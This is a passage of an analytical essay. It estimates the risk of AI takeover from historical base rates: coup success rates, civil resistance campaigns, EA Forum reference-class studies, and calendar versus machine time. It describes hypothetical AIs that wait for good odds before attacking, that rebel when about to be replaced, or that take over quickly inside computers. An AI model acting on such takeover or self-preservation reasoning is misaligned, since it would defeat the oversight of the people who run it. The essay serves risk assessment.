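Coups have become more common again in Africa, however. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups there between August 2020 and November 2025, including two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup the following month and failed. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani in the capital for several hours and lost. Tchiani commanded the presidential guard until 2023, when he overthrew the president and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents.

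In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop. An insurgency helped bring the officers to power, it got worse under them, and the junior soldiers who bore the losses turned against them. If he is right, one coup can make the next more likely, so coups are not independent events.

In 2025 a garrison in Niger mutinied over its living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The mutiny would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the soldiers did not try to remove Tchiani. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added the August 2026 attempt to their data and say substantial revisions are coming, so the totals may change.

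### Campaigns from outside the state

Coup plotters begin inside the state, often with its weapons. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which began outside the state. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 26 per cent of the violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones.

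Violent campaigns therefore succeeded about half as often as coups do, which fits the idea that it helps to start with hard power. The comparison is rough because a coup usually lasts hours or days, while a campaign can last years. Chenoweth and Stephan also took their violent cases from a list of conflicts that had killed at least 1,000 people, which left out the many rebellions that governments crushed at the start. Including those would lower the success rate of violent campaigns further.

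Both kinds of campaign have succeeded less often since 2010. In a later count that runs to 2019, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded in that period. Campaigns had become smaller, and governments had learned how to counter them. Chenoweth had also reported that no campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, but later found two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Very few campaigns had ever been that large, so the absence of failures among them was always weak evidence.

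Nonviolent campaigns are a poor guide to what AI systems could achieve by refusing to work. These campaigns often win because soldiers won't shoot into a crowd that may include their neighbours, and soldiers would probably be less reluctant to switch off a server.

### What to divide by

About half of all coup attempts succeed, but a country's chance of a successful coup in a given year is much lower. Zhu counts more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, one for each country in each year. There were about four attempts and two successes per hundred country-years. A country with a steady 2 per cent chance each year would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one successful coup in fifty years. Few countries are close to this average. Bolivia had 23 attempts, while Mexico had none during its long authoritarian rule.

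The rate falls again for a single group of officers. Suppose every country had 100 military units whose commanders could lead a coup. Two successes per 100 country-years would then be two per 10,000 unit-years, or 0.02 per cent a year for each unit.

The same 245 successes therefore give a rate of 50 per cent, 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent, depending on what they are divided by. The first rate is the right one for someone who learns that tanks are on the way to the palace, the second for someone considering opening a factory in an average country, and the third for a president wondering about one particular regiment.

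The success rate also depends on whether plots are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them.

Nobody knows how many conspiracies are missing from the list, or how many of those on it were real. Powell and Thyne leave plots out because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify repression. News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) describes a recent example. Local media reported that security forces had stopped a plot on 3 January, but two days later the government had released no formal statement and the largest international news organisations had not covered it. False stories about coups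 in Burkina Faso had circulated all through the previous year, including a faked video of a military attaché exposing a plot.

Choosing a denominator is even harder for AI. If each of 300 million copies had a one in a million chance of starting a takeover attempt in a given year, the expected number of attempts that year would be 300. But copies of one system may behave alike, so the same average could instead come from a long period with no attempts followed by a very large one, which would be a quite different danger.

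### A record of no successes

No group has ruled the whole world. The British Empire at its largest held about a quarter of the world's land and people. This record is some evidence that world rule is hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that the chance is zero.

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. They start as if they had already seen half a success and half a failure, then add the real cases. After n failures and no successes, the estimated chance of success next time is:

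0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

If a thousand past states each count as a failed attempt, the estimate is 0.05 per cent. If only four ever made a serious attempt, it is 10 per cent. If nobody has ever been in a position to try, the estimate is 50 per cent, which is the assumption the calculation began with.

The low figure is hard to defend because it counts rulers who never tried to rule the world as having failed to do so. Most rulers in history did not know that some of the continents existed, and before the telegraph an order would have taken months to travel around the world. But 50 per cent is no better, because it is not based on any information about world rule.

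### Plotters choose their moment

A coup attempt is not a random sample of what soldiers could do. An officer who fails may go to prison or die, so he will usually wait until he thinks he can win. Suppose that 1,000 groups of officers would like to take power. If they had to act tomorrow, 900 of them would have a 5 per cent chance of success and the other 100 would have a 50 per cent chance. If only those 100 try, historians will record a success rate of 50 per cent. The average for all 1,000 groups is:

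(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 9.5%

The success rate among actual attempts would overstate a typical group's chances by a factor of more than five.

Zhu argues that real plotters behave this way. If they stand to gain about as much from success as they would lose from failure, they should act only when their chance is better than even, and the actual success rate since 1950 is 49.9 per cent. That figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because if every plotter insisted on at least an even chance and judged it correctly, some would have much better odds than they required, and the average would be well above 50 per cent. An average of about half suggests that many plotters overrate their chances, or that they act on worse odds because they expect the ruler to remove them anyway, as the Mamluks did in 1250.

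Comparing types of government gives better evidence. The attempt rates below are calculated from Zhu's counts. In a personalist regime, one leader controls the army and the succession. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls them.

| Type of government | Attempts per 100 country-years | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist | 7.7 | 44% |
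| Dominant-party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

Soldiers tried to overthrow military governments more than seven times as often as they tried to overthrow democracies, but about the same share of attempts succeeded. If plotters chose their moments at random, we would expect them to fail more often against stable governments. One explanation is that officers in a stable country act only on the rare occasions when the government is weak.

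The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the type of government affects how many officers want a coup but not how likely a coup is to work. Zhu tested whether the unmeasured causes of attempts were also causes of success. The estimated correlation was 0.71, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.445). Zhu accepts that selection may be weaker than expected. Plotters very plausibly pick their moment, but these data don't show how much difference that makes.

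Governments' precautions against coups can also make attempts rarer but more likely to succeed. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) starts from the expectation that a well-funded army will be less willing to rebel but more capable of it. Someone who looked only at the number of attempts, or only at the success rate, would then misjudge the policy. Developers who give an AI more resources to keep it cooperative would face the same trade-off.

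Selection makes the coup record too alarming a guide to some AIs but not others. A system that attacked whenever it had a goal people disliked would resemble the average of the 1,000 groups, and would usually fail. A patient system that could estimate its chances well would resemble the 100 groups that tried, or do better than they did. Selection can also make the record too reassuring. Many armies could overthrow their governments but don't, because their officers are content or think it would be wrong. The low rate of coups in rich democracies is therefore poor evidence that coups there would fail, and suggests instead that groups able to take power often have little wish to.

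### Reference classes for AI

A 2023 EA Forum study tried to estimate the risk from AI using base rates. Its author collected dozens of them for two outcomes: that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction by 2070, and that it comes to control the resources people now control. The author averaged the rates within each of six main classes, giving less weight to rates that seemed less relevant and replacing any value of zero or 100 per cent with the next most extreme one.

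| Reference class | Average for extinction | Average for control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies, compared with individuals | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Faulty products, such as recalled cars and drugs | 2.3% | – |

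The author thought AI perhaps fits most obviously into the class of earlier inventions. No invention that people might have expected to destroy humanity has done so, and the author therefore uses the formula for events that have never happened. The formula gives about 6 per cent with 7 such inventions and 0.6 per cent with 81, which is roughly the range the author reports. The estimate thus depends on how many past inventions someone thinks would have looked dangerous in advance. The record also could not have included a case of human extinction, because nobody would have been left to write it down.

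The method of averaging matters almost as much. If one measure gives 50 per cent and another gives 0.005 per cent, their ordinary average is about 25 per cent, but their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.5 per cent. The study's ordinary average for the share of resources that a newly capable species captures is 6 per cent, and its geometric average is 0.014 per cent.

Together, the reference classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent depending on the method. For control of resources, the range is 5 to 60 per cent, with averages from 16 to 26 per cent. The author concludes that people can have grounds for concern about AI without relying on speculative arguments, but that most of the classes don't support a chance of disaster above one half.

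AI systems could control resources without taking over. In a later comment, the author explained that the 5 to 60 per cent is an estimate of how much of the future will depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still be telling the systems what to do. When asked about the loss of human control, the author guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of the future. This guess was a rough midpoint between the two results and was not based on its own reference class.

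The author calls the study a rough, non-academic exercise that is sometimes "fast and loose" about the model behind it, and does not recommend treating its results as the final word. At least one figure must be wrong, because the individual estimates of AI's share of the economy run from 34 to 69 per cent but their average is given as 30.5 per cent. The author's own final estimates were all higher than those from the reference classes.

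Readers disputed which cases to include. One suggested adding other human species, since they competed with our ancestors more directly than mammoths did. The author had looked into this and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one other human species out of about 18, a rate close to the average for species in general, but found the evidence too unclear to add a separate class. Another reader feared that the exercise would create false confidence, because an AI might threaten all life on Earth and no earlier species or invention had done that.

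### How power is usually spread

Matthew Barnett used different reference classes to reach his rough estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic takeover within 50 years. He doubted that any AI or united group of AIs could overpower everyone else, because one holder rarely has more than 80 per cent of the wealth, revenue or power in the distributions he looked at. He did not put the chance lower partly because revolutions do happen and seemed to him a reasonable reference class. He wrote this while GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

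A commenter asked why Barnett had left out the distribution of power among biological species, which is much less equal than the distributions he chose. Barnett could answer that species don't trade, make treaties or share courts, while AIs will start out inside human institutions. That is a good reason to give species less weight, but not to leave them out, because the estimate is partly meant to settle whether AIs would keep respecting those institutions.

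Barnett's classes also lead to a different answer if the question is about hard power within a country. Most governments control nearly all the organised armed force in their territory, and where no one does, civil war usually follows. It is therefore normal for one holder to have more than 80 per cent of hard power within a country, but there is no known case of this in the world as a whole. His argument depends on AIs being more like a set of countries than like groups within one country. That seems more likely if many developers have systems of similar strength than if one developer is far ahead.

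### Calendar time and machine time

Barnett's 10 per cent figure covers fifty calendar years. Several of his readers argued that calendar time is the wrong measure, because wars and revolutions might happen much faster if AIs think and act much faster than people.

Suppose that the chance of a takeover is h in each period and never changes. The chance of at least one takeover in n periods is:

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

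If h is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If events run ten times faster, fifty calendar years contain as much history as 500 years did before, and the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The same change would raise Barnett's 10 per cent to 65 per cent.

Robin Hanson, who wanted people to prefer law to values, raises a similar worry in *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy run by digital copies of human brains. A typical copy might experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Hanson thinks people's property might be safe only while the copies' society stayed stable, and that nobody could promise it would stay stable for tens of thousands of years as the copies experience them. A person who lived on investments in that society for a few decades of retirement might need it to last, in the copies' time, longer than any human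 state has.

Barnett replied that the past doesn't support this. He recalled an analysis of historical wars that found little sign that they became more frequent as economies grew, even though people make many more decisions every year in a larger economy. Coups also fit his argument, since they became rarer between the 1960s and 2010 while the world economy grew several times over, and Zhu finds that richer countries have a lower risk of them.

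One critic answered that economic growth had never made anybody think ten times faster. It had produced more people and machines, but a meeting of generals still took about as long as it did a century earlier. The critic expected AI to speed up thinking roughly a thousand times. The critic also noted that there had been too few wars for their frequency to prove much either way.

Barnett doubted that AIs would be so fast. GPT-4 produced text more slowly than the model before it, and people often preferred it because its answers were better. He guessed that developers would keep giving up speed for quality, and that AIs doing the most important work would end up running at ten to a hundred times human speed. Even ten times human speed could be enough for the jump from 5 to 39 per cent, if events sped up as much as thinking did.

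Attacks on computer systems may run at close to machine speed, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. But a takeover that needed robots, factories or the loyalty of an army would have to wait for machinery and for people to change their minds. The tenfold calculation is therefore most convincing for conflicts that AIs could start and finish inside computers.

Like the Mamluks, an AI might be most likely to rebel when someone is about to replace it. The risk would then depend more on the number of replacements than on how much time passes. If each replacement carried a 1 per cent risk, two a year would add up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one rebellion in fifty years. Over the same period, a dynasty that changed rulers every twenty years, with the same risk at each change, would face a total risk of only 2 or 3 per cent. The risk per replacement could also fall if developers learned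 from each one how to make the next safer.

### Outside the range of past cases

In every coup attempt in Powell and Thyne's data, people faced other people of roughly equal ability. Using these coups to predict what far more capable AIs would do is much like testing a bridge with loads of up to ten tonnes and then predicting how it will behave under a hundred. An engineer can use the tests to predict fairly well how the bridge will bend under twelve tonnes, but they are much less informative about a hundred, because the bridge may break.

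Historical rates show that small groups can take power from much larger ones, but often fail. Plotters who start inside the state do better than rebels who start outside it, and attempts are much more common where the ruler is a general than where a party or a constitution settles who governs. These patterns are reasons to be careful about which AIs get access to weapons and how people replace those AIs. But the data can't show how the odds change as one side becomes far more intelligent than the other, because the two sides of a coup have never differed much in intelligence.

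One way to use a base rate honestly is to give it only part of the forecast. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI is a more extreme case of a familiar kind, with a 2 per cent risk of takeover, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a different kind of case, with a 40 per cent risk. The total risk is:

(0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 40%) = 13.4%

If better historical research doubled the 2 per cent, the total would rise only to 14.8 per cent. If evidence about AI halved the 40 per cent, the total would fall to 7.4 per cent. Someone with these views would learn much more from finding out whether AIs can do without people and whether rival systems would join forces than from counting more coups.
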